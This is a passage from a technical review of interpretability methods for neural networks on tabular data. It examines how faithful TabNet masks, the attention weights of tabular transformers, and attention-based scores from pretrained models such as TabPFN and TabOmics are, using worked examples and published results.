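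The evidence about the masks themselves consists of pictures for two of the datasets. On Syn2, the masks were almost zero outside the four relevant columns. On Syn4, one mask focused on the switch column, and the irrelevant columns again got almost nothing. This is a good result, because L2X and INVASE often left the switch out. However, Arık and Pfister made the pictures with networks trained on 10 million rows, which gave sharper masks, while the networks in the table were trained on 10,000. They give no recovery rates for the smaller size, which is closer to that of many real datasets. The columns are also independent, so the test cannot show how the masks divide credit between correlated columns.

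### TabNet on mushrooms and census data

For real data, Arık and Pfister used a table of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous. Odor alone predicts the label with more than 98.5% accuracy. TabNet gave odor 43% of the total importance, while LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave it less than 30% in an earlier study. Arık and Pfister present TabNet's larger share as the better result.

The comparison doesn't show that TabNet's score is more faithful. The accuracy of predicting from odor alone is a property of the dataset, and a network can reach high accuracy through other columns that carry the same information. TabNet classified every test row correctly, so it must have used something besides odor. The figures for the other methods come from a different study and probably describe a different network. A direct test would have been to shuffle the odor column and measure how much the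 trained TabNet's accuracy fell.

Arık and Pfister compare TabNet's ranking of 12 columns in the Adult data with published rankings from SHAP and XGBoost, and describe the rankings as consistent. All three rank age first. TabNet's ranking has a rank correlation of 0.64 with SHAP's and 0.71 with XGBoost's, while the correlation between those two is 0.48. TabNet is therefore not an outlier, but some columns are ranked very differently. For example, SHAP ranks marital status second and TabNet ranks it ninth, possibly because the data also has a family relationship column that largely repeats marital status, so different models can use either. As with TabSHAP, agreement between scores for different models cannot establish that any of the scores is faithful.

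### Two networks named InterpreTabNet

Two groups have tried to improve TabNet's masks, and both called their network *InterpreTabNet*. Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024) wanted masks that are easier to read, because TabNet often selects the same columns in several steps and its masks can spread over many columns. They draw each mask from a Gumbel-Softmax distribution, a smooth approximation of picking one column at random with learned probabilities. They also reward the network for making the masks of different steps differ.

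This reward can change what the network relies on. In the running example, X1 carries everything that X2 could add. With the reward, a network that would otherwise use X1 in two steps may use X2 in one of them. The masks might describe that network correctly, but they would mislead a user who wanted to know whether the prediction requires X2. Si and colleagues choose the strength of the reward partly by how the masks look, using criteria such as how many features stand out.

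The InterpreTabNet paper's tests of faithfulness are weak. It reports that the network beat existing methods on four of the six synthetic datasets and treats this as evidence of faithfulness, but accuracy does not test the masks. A figure for a dataset with four relevant columns bears more directly on faithfulness. Most of InterpreTabNet's masks highlight those columns more clearly than TabNet's do. The paper also reports asking 20 graduate students which method's figure was best for finding the important features. Thirteen chose InterpreTabNet and three chose TabNet. This measures how clear the figures look, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

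Sparser masks reduced accuracy on some tables. On the mushroom data, accuracy fell from 99.9% with TabNet to 96.6%, which is lower than a model can achieve using odor alone. On the Adult data, it rose from 85.6% to 87.4%.

Wa and colleagues added two layers to the network that computes TabNet's masks, replaced sparsemax with entmax, which has adjustable sparsity, and replaced ReLU with a mixture of three activation functions. Their model predicted default with 82.5% accuracy on 30,000 records of credit-card customers in Taiwan, compared with 82.1% for TabNet. They were mainly interested in whether the importance scores stay the same after retraining.

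### Stability across seeds

To measure stability, Wa and colleagues drew samples of three sizes from the credit-card data and trained nine networks of each kind on each sample. They computed the correlation between the scores of every pair of networks and assigned each correlation a value by band. The value is 0.2 for correlations between 0 and 0.3 and rises in steps to 1 for those above 0.9. Their stability measure is the average value over all pairs.

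| Training rows | TabNet | InterpreTabNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2,333 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

No pair of TabNets had a correlation above 0.9 at any sample size, and with 5,000 rows a third of the pairs were below 0.3. A bank that trained TabNet twice on a sample of this size could easily get two different lists of important columns. InterpreTabNet had a higher average correlation at every size, but with 10,000 rows 19% of its pairs were below 0.3, compared with 7% for TabNet. In a separate test on all 30,000 records, InterpreTabNet's stability was 0.98, close to the 0.99 of a random forest.

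Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, found that neural methods for ranking features are sensitive to the random seed. Their method, XTab, trains a shallow mask network ten times with different seeds and averages the ten sets of weights. On the Adult data, its rankings varied less over ten seeds than TabNet's. XTab then trains one more mask and uses the sum of the averaged and new masks for prediction, but takes the importance scores from the averaged mask alone. The scores are stable partly because they leave out the new mask, which the final network uses.

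Their main synthetic test, SynRank, illustrates how hard instability is to interpret. It has ten columns, and the label depends on a different column in each of three groups of rows:

- In 45% of rows, column 6 is close to −10 and the label is almost always 1.
- In 35% of rows, column 1 is close to 10 and the label is almost always 0.
- In the other 20%, the label depends weakly on column 2.

Uçar and Hajiramezanali expect a correct method to rank column 6 first, column 1 second and column 2 third, and XTab did so consistently. But a network can classify about 90% of the rows correctly using either column 6 or column 1 alone. Faithful scores could therefore differ from seed to seed.

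The same doubt applies to the nine TabNets, and computing permutation importance for each would help settle it. If the permutation rankings were similar while the masks differed, the problem would be in the masks.

### Masks beside permutation importance

Wa and colleagues computed permutation importance for InterpreTabNet, but only to see how much it varied. The permutation scores had the lowest variance on the credit-card data, where the masks were also most stable. Two stable scores can still rank the columns differently, and Wa and colleagues do not report how closely the masks' ranking matched that of the permutation scores.

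*OPTIMUS* (Schneuwly Diaz, Vu and colleagues, 2025), a study of Alzheimer's disease, came closer to a comparison. The researchers used data from 1,205 people to predict scores for memory, language, executive function and visuospatial ability. The inputs were the thickness of 200 brain regions, the activity of 54 genes and six other biological measures. TabNet predicted the scores better than the other models they tried, but they judged which inputs mattered mainly by permutation importance, averaged over ten shuffles. The *APOE* ε4 gene variant, a well-known risk factor, was among the top features for all four abilities.

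The study plots the mask scores and Shapley values only in its supplement, without measuring how well they agree with the permutation scores. Permutation importance is also an imperfect standard for these data, because the thickness of one brain region correlates strongly with that of others. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues mention this limitation. They tried Owen values, which extend Shapley values to groups of correlated features, but many imaging features then got almost no importance.

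Direct tests of masks may be rare because of the computation involved. *ProtoGate* (2023), which presents a network for biomedical tables with many columns, defines a real test of faithfulness as removing each feature, retraining the model and correlating the loss of accuracy with the scores. It calls this impractical when there are many columns. But testing a mask's faithfulness to one trained network doesn't require retraining. Shuffling each of the 260 inputs in the Alzheimer's study ten times would take 2,600 passes over the test rows with the same trained TabNet. The network should recompute its masks after every shuffle, so that the test also detects columns that affect the output only by changing the masks.

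## Attention weights in tabular transformers

TabNet masks the columns of a row, whereas a transformer turns each column into a vector, called a token, and mixes the tokens over several layers. A token's attention weights are the shares it takes from each token, including itself. They are positive and add up to 1. People turn these weights into importance scores in several ways.

### From columns to tokens

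Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, presented FT-Transformer, which adapts the standard transformer to tables. It processes a row as follows:

1. Turn each column into a token. For a numerical column with value xⱼ, the token is bⱼ + xⱼ·Wⱼ, where bⱼ and Wⱼ are learned vectors. For a categorical column, a learned vector for the observed category replaces xⱼ·Wⱼ.
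2. Add a summary token, which starts out the same for every row.
3. Compute three vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value vector v.
4. Add the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ to each token i, and pass the token through a small network.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 in each further layer, then compute the prediction from the summary token alone.

The attention weights in step 4 are

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

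where d is the length of a query. Each layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. Step 4 adds the average to the token instead of replacing the token, so earlier content stays in place. Engineers call this a residual connection.

Other designs limit what the attention weights can show. TabTransformer applies attention only to categorical columns and adds the numerical ones after the last attention layer, so its weights include no scores for numerical columns such as age or income. SAINT applies attention between rows as well as between columns, and the column weights do not reflect the information that comes from other rows.

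### Six readings of the same weights

Suppose a transformer for the running example has one head per layer and the following attention weights for one row. Each line lists one token's weights on the columns. To keep the example small, every token's weight on the summary token is zero.

| Receiving token | From X1 | From X2 | From X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| X2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
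| X3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Summary | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Gorishniy and colleagues use the last line of the attention matrix, which holds the summary token's weights, because FT-Transformer predicts from that token. They average these weights over all heads and layers to get a local score, then over data rows to get a global one. Borisov and colleagues tried two scores based on the weights between columns. One sums the weights that all column tokens place on column j, and the other uses only the diagonal, the weight each token places on itself. *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2025) instead discards the diagonal and rescales the rest of each line to sum to 1.

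Two methods combine attention weights across layers. One is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It replaces each layer's matrix of weights A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, to account for the residual connection, and then multiplies the matrices of all the layers. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, this amounts to multiplying the weights along each path from an input to a final token and adding the products.

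Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023), in *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*, treat the tokens in each layer as points in a graph and keep only the path with the largest product of attention weights. They rank the column at the start of that path first, then delete that starting point and search again. Their printed formula swaps the giving and receiving tokens, which may be a misprint.

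The table applies all six readings to the example, assuming that a second layer has the same weights as the first.

| Reading | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token's weights | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Column sums | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Diagonal | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Diagonal removed, lines rescaled, average | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Rollout to the summary token | 0.345 | 0.195 | 0.210 |
| Strongest path between columns | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

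Each of the three columns ranks first under at least one way of reading the attention weights. The weights alone are not enough to tell which ranking is right, because they do not determine what the network computes.

### A weight is not a contribution

Each column's token contributes its attention weight times its value vector to the attention output. Suppose each value vector is a single number, and two columns have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 0.1 and 3. Their contributions are 0.08 and 0.6. The second column has a quarter of the first one's weight but contributes 7.5 times as much.

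A column's attention weight can misrepresent its effect on the output in every row. Leaving aside normalisation, a one-layer transformer can compute X1 + X3 with a query of zero, which gives the three columns and the summary token a weight of 0.25 each. The value vectors are 4·X1 for the first column, 4·X3 for the third, and 0 for the second column and the summary token. X2 gets the same weight as X1 and X3, although it has no effect on the output. Different queries and value vectors could give X2 most of the weight without changing the function, just as a softmax gate can be large on a column that has no effect on the next layer.

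Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 to analyse the lengths of the weighted vectors as well as the weights. In this example, this method would correctly give X2 a score of zero. It would not help if a later layer ignored the direction of a long vector.

### Mixing in earlier layers

After the first layer, a token no longer represents only its own column. In the running example, suppose the token at X2's position puts all its first-layer weight on X1, and every other token puts all its weight on itself. In the second layer, the summary token puts half its weight on X2's position and half on X3's. The second layer's value vectors can keep the part of the token at X2's position that came from X1 and drop the part that came from X2. The network then still computes X1 + X3, even though the second layer's weights on the positions of X1, X2 and X3 are 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

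Rollout corrects only part of this error. It gives X1, X2 and X3 scores of 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25, so X1 gets some credit, but X2 gets just as much. Rollout assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of the result and that later layers use all of it. In a real layer, the average that attention adds might be a hundredth of the token's length or ten times its length. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies rollout to regression transformers, treats it as describing exchange through attention, not how the tokens themselves change.

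A column can also control where attention goes. The switch from earlier sections outputs A when S is 0 and B when S is 1. In the first layer of a two-layer transformer, the tokens for A and B can attend to S while the summary token attends almost entirely to itself. In the second layer, the summary token attends to A or B, depending on S. The summary token's weight on S is close to zero in both layers, so FT-Transformer's score would rank S last. Column sums would give S credit because the tokens for A and B attend to it.

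### Differences between heads

Averaging attention weights over heads treats all heads as equally important. Suppose the prediction depends entirely on one head, which divides its weight equally between X1 and X3. A second head puts all its weight on X2, but the next layer doesn't use that head's output. The average weights for X1, X2 and X3 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so X2 ranks first even though the prediction doesn't use it.

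In *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (August 2026), JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues measured how much attention heads differ. They trained TransTab, a tabular transformer with six layers of eight heads, on 40 datasets with between 4 and 256 columns. They scored each head by multiplying its output by the gradient of the prediction error with respect to that output, then averaging the absolute value of the product over the training rows. They then removed 10, 20, 30 and 40 of the 48 heads in different orders and measured the area under the ROC curve on test rows.

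There were 160 comparisons, one for each combination of dataset and number of heads removed. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first preserved performance best in 116 of them (72.5%), a random order was best in 33, and removing the highest-scoring heads first was best in 11. The head scores therefore partly indicate which heads the network needs, but they do not measure the importance of columns.

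The important heads were scattered across the layers, in patterns that varied between datasets. In a network trained on software defect data, the layer with the most low-scoring heads also contained the most important one. A user who reads only the last layer may therefore miss important heads, and an average over all heads may mostly reflect heads the network does not need. Weighting the heads by importance might reduce this problem, but JadAllah and colleagues did not test that, and they used only one architecture.

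### The dispute over attention in language models

Researchers on language models argued about these weights before tabular transformers became common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took trained text classifiers and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found them. This is easy to understand when two tokens have the same value vector, since any division of weight between them gives the same average. Serrano and Smith took up the question in the same year in *Is Attention Interpretable?*

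Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had treated each attention weight as if it could be set independently of the parameters that compute it. In a trained network, attention weights cannot be set separately for every input, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to reproduce the original predictions with different attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) notes that this test is also limited, because a network that must reproduce the original's mistakes may have to use similar patterns and therefore similar attention weights.

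For tables, the zero-query transformer resolves the theoretical part of the dispute. It is a complete network rather than a set of attention weights separated from their network, and another complete network can compute the same function with different attention weights. Experiments are needed to determine how closely attention weights match reliance on each feature in the networks people train in practice.

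### Transformers and additive scores

Any score that gives each token a single number describes a prediction as a constant plus a separate term for each token. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) raise a problem for these scores in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, transformers cannot represent such an additive model over inputs of different lengths.

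The proof by Leemann and colleagues uses a text that repeats one word. The attention weights add up to 1, so the attention output is an average of identical value vectors, which is the same for one copy as for ten. The same reasoning applies to every further layer, so the prediction does not change. An additive model would add the word's term once for each copy. The proof leaves out position codes, which could in principle carry information about the text's length. Leemann and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2, two language models that use such codes, on artificial texts with an additive rule. The outputs still stayed almost constant as the number of copies grew. KernelSHAP scored the word too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

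The theorem does not directly apply to complete rows of a table, which all have the same number of columns. For such rows, the zero-query transformer computes the additive function X1 + X3 exactly. The problem returns when a method deletes tokens. Deleting X2's token raises the weights on the remaining three tokens from 1/4 to 1/3. For the row (1, 1, 1), the output then rises from 2 to 2.67, even though it does not depend on X2's value. Replacing X2 with its mean leaves the output at 2. Ablation and Shapley estimates for a transformer trained on complete rows should therefore change a column's value and keep its token.

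Leemann and colleagues propose a different description, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives each token a value vᵢ, which is its effect when it appears alone, and an importance sᵢ, which sets its weight relative to the others:

F = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

F is the log-odds that the label is 1. To explain a prediction, software can repeatedly delete random tokens, record the outputs, and fit the values and importances that best reproduce them.

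One number per token may not be enough. In the earlier example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on values of 0.1 and 3 give an output of 0.68. Setting the first value to 0 lowers the output by only 0.08. Deleting the first token instead raises it by 2.32, because the second token then gets all the weight. No single score for the first token can predict both changes, but SLALOM's formula can.

On reviews with up to ten words deleted, SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. When Leemann and colleagues tested only how the words ranked in importance, a single score combining SLALOM's two numbers did about as well as SHAP, so SLALOM's advantage is mainly in predicting the size of an effect. These tests used text. A tabular transformer trained on complete rows has never received a row with missing tokens, so its outputs for such rows could distort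 SLALOM's scores, just as unrealistic rows distort permutation scores.

### Two early tests on tables

In *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Gorishniy and colleagues compared both the summary token's average attention weights and integrated gradients with permutation importance on eight datasets. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the permutation ranking, averaged over five runs.

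| Dataset | Columns | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 8 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Helena | 27 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Jannis | 54 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Higgs | 28 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| ALOI | 128 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Year | 90 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Covertype | 54 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Microsoft | 136 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

Attention averaged 0.84 and integrated gradients 0.74. Attention scored higher on five of the eight datasets, with the largest gaps on Year and Microsoft. It also needs only one pass through the network per row, while permutation needs one pass for each column and one more for the original data. Gorishniy and colleagues concluded that averaged attention can be a good choice given the computation it requires.

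This is the best evidence that attention weights can reflect how much a trained tabular transformer relies on each column, because permutation importance measures that reliance directly in the same network. But the permutation ranking has faults. Gorishniy and colleagues computed it on the training rows, where noise columns that the network has memorised can look useful. They also treated every column in these eight datasets as numerical, including Covertype's 44 yes/no inputs, which encode just two categorical columns, wilderness area and soil type. Shuffling one soil-type input alone can produce a patch of forest with two soil types or none.

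Borisov and colleagues reached a much less favorable result in 2022. For each of 750 rows of the Adult data, they correlated each model's scores with the absolute KernelSHAP values.

| Model and reading | Rank correlation with KernelSHAP |
|---|---|
| TabTransformer, column sums | −0.01 |
| TabTransformer, diagonal | 0.00 |
| SAINT, column sums | −0.04 |
| SAINT, diagonal | 0.01 |
| TabNet, masks | 0.07 |

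All five are close to zero, which is what random scores would give. Borisov and colleagues also drew deletion curves, retraining the model after each removal and averaging over 15 runs. When they removed the highest-ranked columns first, accuracy fell fastest for TabNet and for TabTransformer's diagonal. When they removed the lowest-ranked columns first, only TabNet was significantly better than the others. Using the diagonal instead of column sums improved TabTransformer's results but made almost no difference for SAINT.

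### How both results can hold

The correlations of about 0.84 and about 0 measure different things. Gorishniy and colleagues averaged attention over many rows before comparing it with a global ranking, whereas Borisov and colleagues compared scores within single rows. Suppose a network computes 1.1·X1 + X3, and attention gives X1 and X3 weights of 0.52 and 0.48 in every row. The global ranking from attention is right, so its correlation with permutation importance is 1. But the local Shapley values are 1.1·X1 and X3, and the Shapley value for X3 is larger in absolute value in 47% of rows. With two columns, the correlation in each row is either 1 or −1, and the average across rows is 0.06.

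This is probably only part of the explanation. If the network computed 2·X1 + X3 and attention still ranked X1 first in every row, the average local correlation would be 0.41. The columns of the Adult data probably differ in importance at least as much as the columns in this example, so a correct global ranking should have produced a clearly positive correlation.

Importance scores taken from attention weights also differ in what they measure. FT-Transformer predicts from the summary token, so that token's weights can at least affect the prediction. Column sums of the attention matrix also include attention between features that may never affect the prediction, and the diagonal includes only each token's attention to itself. TabTransformer's attention cannot rank the six numerical features of the Adult dataset against the eight categorical ones.

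The reference scores also measure different things. A column's KernelSHAP score is small in any row where its value has about the same effect as the background values, even if the network relies on the column heavily in other rows. Permutation importance averages over all these rows. TabTransformer's diagonal could also do well on the retraining deletion curves and still have a correlation of 0.00 with KernelSHAP in single rows, because the curves use its average scores and depend on how hard columns are to replace.

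The two groups also used different networks, and Adult was not one of the eight datasets in the first attention test. To separate these explanations, an experiment could train a single FT-Transformer on Adult, compute every type of attention score, and compare the averages with permutation importance on test rows and the local scores with KernelSHAP. Until someone runs it, attention is safer to use as a quick global ranking to check against permutation importance than as an explanation of why one applicant was refused.

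### Later tests

Treviño Gavito and colleagues evaluated their strongest-path method in 2023. They grouped related columns and made one token per group, with five groups for forest cover, four for network intrusions and eight for a private dataset. Because several heads make the graph hard to interpret, they trained an ordinary transformer, then trained a second one with four single-head layers to reproduce its predictions. The paths describe this second network. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 0.887 on the intrusion data, compared with 0.908 for the original, so the two networks do not always predict the same class.

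Each method picked the two most important groups in each row. On average, the strongest-path method and any other method had at least one group in common in more than 75% of rows. For comparison, two random pairs would overlap 70% of the time with five groups and 83% with four. Taking each method's most frequent choice over repeated runs raised the overlap to more than 92%. This is above chance, but methods that all favor the same few groups would also overlap often.

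Treviño Gavito and colleagues also examined the data directly and found that soil type clearly separates some forest classes. The attention readings from their single-head network ranked soil type highly more often than SHAP did. But the separation is evidence about the data, not about what the network uses, since a network can predict the classes from other columns. They aim only for plausible explanations, which need not be faithful, and their tests fit that aim.

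The most favorable deletion results come from sTabNet, a non-transformer network presented in *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* (Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues, 2024). It places an attention layer in front of a sparse feed-forward network, in which each neuron connects only to a group of related columns, such as genes in the same biological pathway. On artificial data, removing the highest-attention columns first sharply reduced accuracy, and removing the lowest-attention columns first showed that the layer had identified the noise columns. As Raieli and colleagues added more noise columns, XGBoost's importance scores for the informative columns fell, while sTabNet's attention scores stayed stable.

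Raieli and colleagues conclude that attention separates informative columns from noise better than SHAP does. However, they computed the SHAP values for XGBoost, so the comparison partly reflects how well each model learned the task. On breast cancer data, where nobody knows the true importance of each column, they found that the 100 columns with the highest attention were rich in genes linked to cancer. This makes the ranking plausible but doesn't test which columns the network used. sTabNet's attention layer also works more like a gate than a token mixer, so its results are weak evidence about FT-Transformer or SAINT.

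More recent papers have not settled whether attention weights are faithful in transformers trained on one table. The 2025 skin-lesion paper judged its attention scores by whether they favored clinically meaningful columns, such as lesion location and growth. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) and *TabOmics* (2026) checked attention in pretrained models against columns planted in synthetic tables.

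## Scores from pretrained tabular models

The transformers in the last section learn their weights from the table they make predictions for. TabPFN and its successors are tabular foundation models, so their weights stay fixed and they take the new table's labelled rows as input. Removing a column therefore requires no retraining, but every prediction is slow. An importance score for these models describes the fixed weights and the labelled rows together.

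### One forward pass over a table

*TabOmics* presents a family of small pretrained models for tables with thousands of molecular measurements. The design follows TabPFNv2, the second version of TabPFN, and makes predictions as follows:

1. Put the labelled rows, called the context, in one table with the rows to predict. Standardise each column using the context rows only.
2. Turn every cell into a token. Add a label token to each row, which holds the label in a context row and a placeholder in a row to predict.
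3. Let each token take in information from all the tokens in its own row.
4. Let each token take in information from its own column, but only from the context rows.
5. Pass each token through a small network, and repeat steps 3 to 5 in each of 12 blocks.
6. Convert the final label token of each row to predict into class probabilities.

A good model of this kind outputs roughly X1 + X3 when given enough context rows from the running example, but the same network weights compute a different function when the context rows are different. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that TabPFNv2's predictions closely follow a weighted vote among the labels of the context rows, so flipping the labels of the most heavily weighted rows corrupts the vote. A bank that adds last month's applicants to the context has therefore changed its model, even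 though the network's weights are the same, and should recompute its importance scores.

An auditor can shuffle a column in two ways with a pretrained model. If the auditor shuffles X1 only in the rows to predict, the context still leads the model to compute X1 + X3, and the error rises by 2. If the auditor also shuffles X1 in the context, X1 looks like noise there, and a good model switches to 0.9·X2 + X3. The table shows the scores for an ideal model with a large context.

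| Procedure | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the column in the rows to predict | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shuffle it in the context too | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete it from the whole table | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |

Only the top line measures reliance. Shuffling a feature's values across the whole table before splitting it into context and test rows is an easy mistake that turns permutation importance into a form of retraining ablation.

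Some pretrained models also leave columns out. TabPFN-3.5 averages several passes over the table and uses at most 768 columns in each, so eight passes cover at most about 6,000. If the table has 20,000 genes and the model is predicting a disease, most genes cannot affect the prediction. A score of zero for one of these genes is faithful, but it is not evidence that the gene is unrelated to the disease.

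### The cost of shuffling and deleting

*The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, a blog post, tested a pretrained model called TabICL on a table with 700 context rows, 300 test rows and five columns. Calculating permutation importance took 104 seconds on a laptop. It required 26 rounds of predictions, one for the original rows and one for each of the five shuffles per column.

In the post's tests with a random forest, scoring one column by deleting it and retraining took about ten times as long as scoring it by permutation. With TabICL, the two methods took about the same time, because "retraining" is just another pass with a narrower table. Deletion with TabICL also avoids the usual chance differences between training runs, because both passes use the same weights.

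Permutation can use even less compute if the permuted test rows share a pass. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, a 2024 paper by Rundel and colleagues that the post summarises, reports that the compute per test row falls as more test rows share a pass. In a model like TabOmics, every row attends to every context row. With 700 context rows and 300 test rows, a pass takes 700 × 700 + 300 × 700 = 700,000 comparisons per column, so 26 separate passes take 18.2 million. Stacking all 26 versions of the test rows in one pass takes about 6 million, because the context rows attend to one another only once. Deletion can't use this shortcut because each deletion changes the context.

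Shuffling or deleting columns one at a time is impractical on the widest tables. On a breast cancer table with 57,133 columns, one pass of TabOmics took 217 seconds on a data-centre GPU. At that speed, running a separate pass for each column would take more than 140 days.

TabPFN accepts missing values, but an experiment by Olsen and Christensen suggests that marking a column as missing in the test rows, with the context unchanged, is a poor way to ablate it. They needed predictions from many different subsets of columns. On a table of abalone measurements, their error was 1.14 when they deleted the unwanted columns from the context and 5.96 when they marked them as missing. They think this is because TabPFN's synthetic training tables rarely had whole columns missing. An ablation score computed by marking columns as missing would partly measure how the model reacts to unfamiliar inputs.

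### Attention from the label to the columns

Attention weights offer a score for every column from the same pass as the prediction. Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN-Wide*, continued the training of TabPFNv2 on synthetic tables with up to several thousand columns, and then ranked columns by the attention that flows from them to the label tokens. TabOmics uses nearly the same score:

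s(j) = (1/(L·H·M)) Σ a(l, h, r, j),

where a(l, h, r, j) is the weight that the label token of row r places on the token of column j, in head h of block l. The sum runs over all L blocks, H heads and M rows. In TabOmics, with 12 blocks and six heads, each row contributes 72 weights per column.

TabPFN-Wide's average includes the context rows, whose label tokens already contain the correct label, while TabOmics averages only over the rows it predicts. The choice of rows made almost no difference in tests of TabOmics on artificial tables.

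This score takes little extra computation because it uses only the label token's line of each attention matrix. On the breast cancer table, that line has 57,133 weights per head, while the full matrices for a single row and block would fill about 39 gigabytes.

The score also requires one token per column. By default, TabPFNv2 puts several columns into one token, adds new features computed from the originals, and may drop some columns. If age and income share a token, its attention weight doesn't show how much belongs to each. To avoid this, Kolberg and colleagues switched these steps off, both when training TabPFN-Wide and when computing scores. Their scores therefore don't describe TabPFNv2 with its default settings.

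As in other transformers, a column's attention weight is not its contribution to the output, so these scores need testing like any others.

### Recovering planted columns in wide tables

*TabOmics* tests the scores on artificial tables with 200 to 30,000 columns. In each table, three, five or seven columns determine the label and the rest are noise. There are 15 tables of each width, each with 50 context rows and 200 test rows. The paper reports recovery AUROC, the probability that an informative column scores higher than a noise column.

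TabOmics achieved a recovery AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86 at every width. TabPFN-Wide did somewhat better on the narrowest tables (0.88 against 0.83) and about equally well from 2,000 columns upwards. The AUROC of a random forest's importance scores fell from 0.73 to 0.53, which is hardly better than chance.

Kolberg and colleagues had found that random forests performed about as well as TabPFN-Wide in a similar test, on tables with up to 5,000 columns. The two results may be compatible, because the tests use different metrics. Kolberg and colleagues measured the share of the k informative columns that appear among the top k. The AUROC also depends on how the missed columns rank. A forest trained on 50 rows splits on only a small fraction of 30,000 columns and scores the others zero, so an informative column that it misses ties with nearly all the noise columns. Attention gives every column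 a positive weight, so a missed column can still rank above most of the noise. For a scientist who can study only ten genes, the top of the list matters more, and the advantage of attention over forests is less certain there.

### Accurate rankings from a model that predicts at chance

The same experiment measured how well each model predicted the labels of the test rows. The table gives the mean AUROC of the predictions.

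| Columns | TabOmics | TabPFN-Wide |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.764 | 0.781 |
| 5,000 | 0.702 | 0.691 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 to 0.65 | 0.548 |
| 30,000 | 0.64 to 0.65 | 0.484 |

With 30,000 columns, TabPFN-Wide predicts no better than chance, but its attention scores still separate the informative columns from the noise about as well as TabOmics's scores do.

The number of noise columns may explain this. Suppose each of five informative columns gets ten times as much attention as a noise column. In a table of 200 columns, the five receive 50/(50 + 195), or 20% of the attention. In a table of 30,000 columns, they receive 50/(50 + 29,995), or 0.17%. The ranking is perfect in both tables, but in the wider one almost everything that flows into the label token comes from noise. *TabOmics* does not test this explanation, and later layers could also lose the signal in other ways.

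This result is a serious problem for the claim that the score is faithful. Because the predictions are already at chance, shuffling the informative columns can hardly make them worse, so the permutation importance of those columns would be about zero. The output might still shift a little when these columns change, but the model would beat chance if it made good use of them. The ranking does identify columns that carry information about the label, so a biologist could still use it to look for candidate genes, but an auditor would be wrong to treat it as a description of what drives the predictions.

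A recovery test therefore cannot establish that attention scores are faithful, even when the model's weights and the scores come from the same pass, because it does not disturb the model's inputs. A direct test would need little compute, since checking a ranking takes far fewer passes than producing one by permutation. One could shuffle the 100 highest-attention columns as a block in the test rows and compare the change in output with the change after shuffling 100 random columns. A deletion curve with ten steps needs about ten passes, however wide the table is.

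### Gene rankings

Nobody knows the right ranking on real data, so *TabOmics* evaluates the scores by how well the top genes predict tumour subtype. Each method ranked the genes in eight cancer datasets, which had 12,000 to 20,500 genes each, using only the training rows. A logistic regression was then trained on each method's top 50 genes.

| Method | AUROC with top 50 genes | Overlap of top 100 between folds | PAM50 genes in top 10 |
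|---|---|---|---|
| TabOmics | 0.955 | 0.34 | 4.8 and 4.2 |
| TabPFN-Wide | 0.956 | 0.38 | 4.2 and 4.4 |
| Random forest | 0.949 | 0.14 | 2.0 and 1.6 |
| ANOVA F statistic | 0.927 | 0.61 | 4.0 and 0.2 |
| Random genes | 0.884 | – | – |

The overlap is the number of genes that two folds' lists share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two lists. An overlap of 0.34 means that two lists of 100 genes have about 51 in common. The last column covers two breast cancer datasets, whose subtype labels come from the expression of about 50 genes called PAM50. Fewer than one in 30 randomly chosen lists would contain any PAM50 genes.

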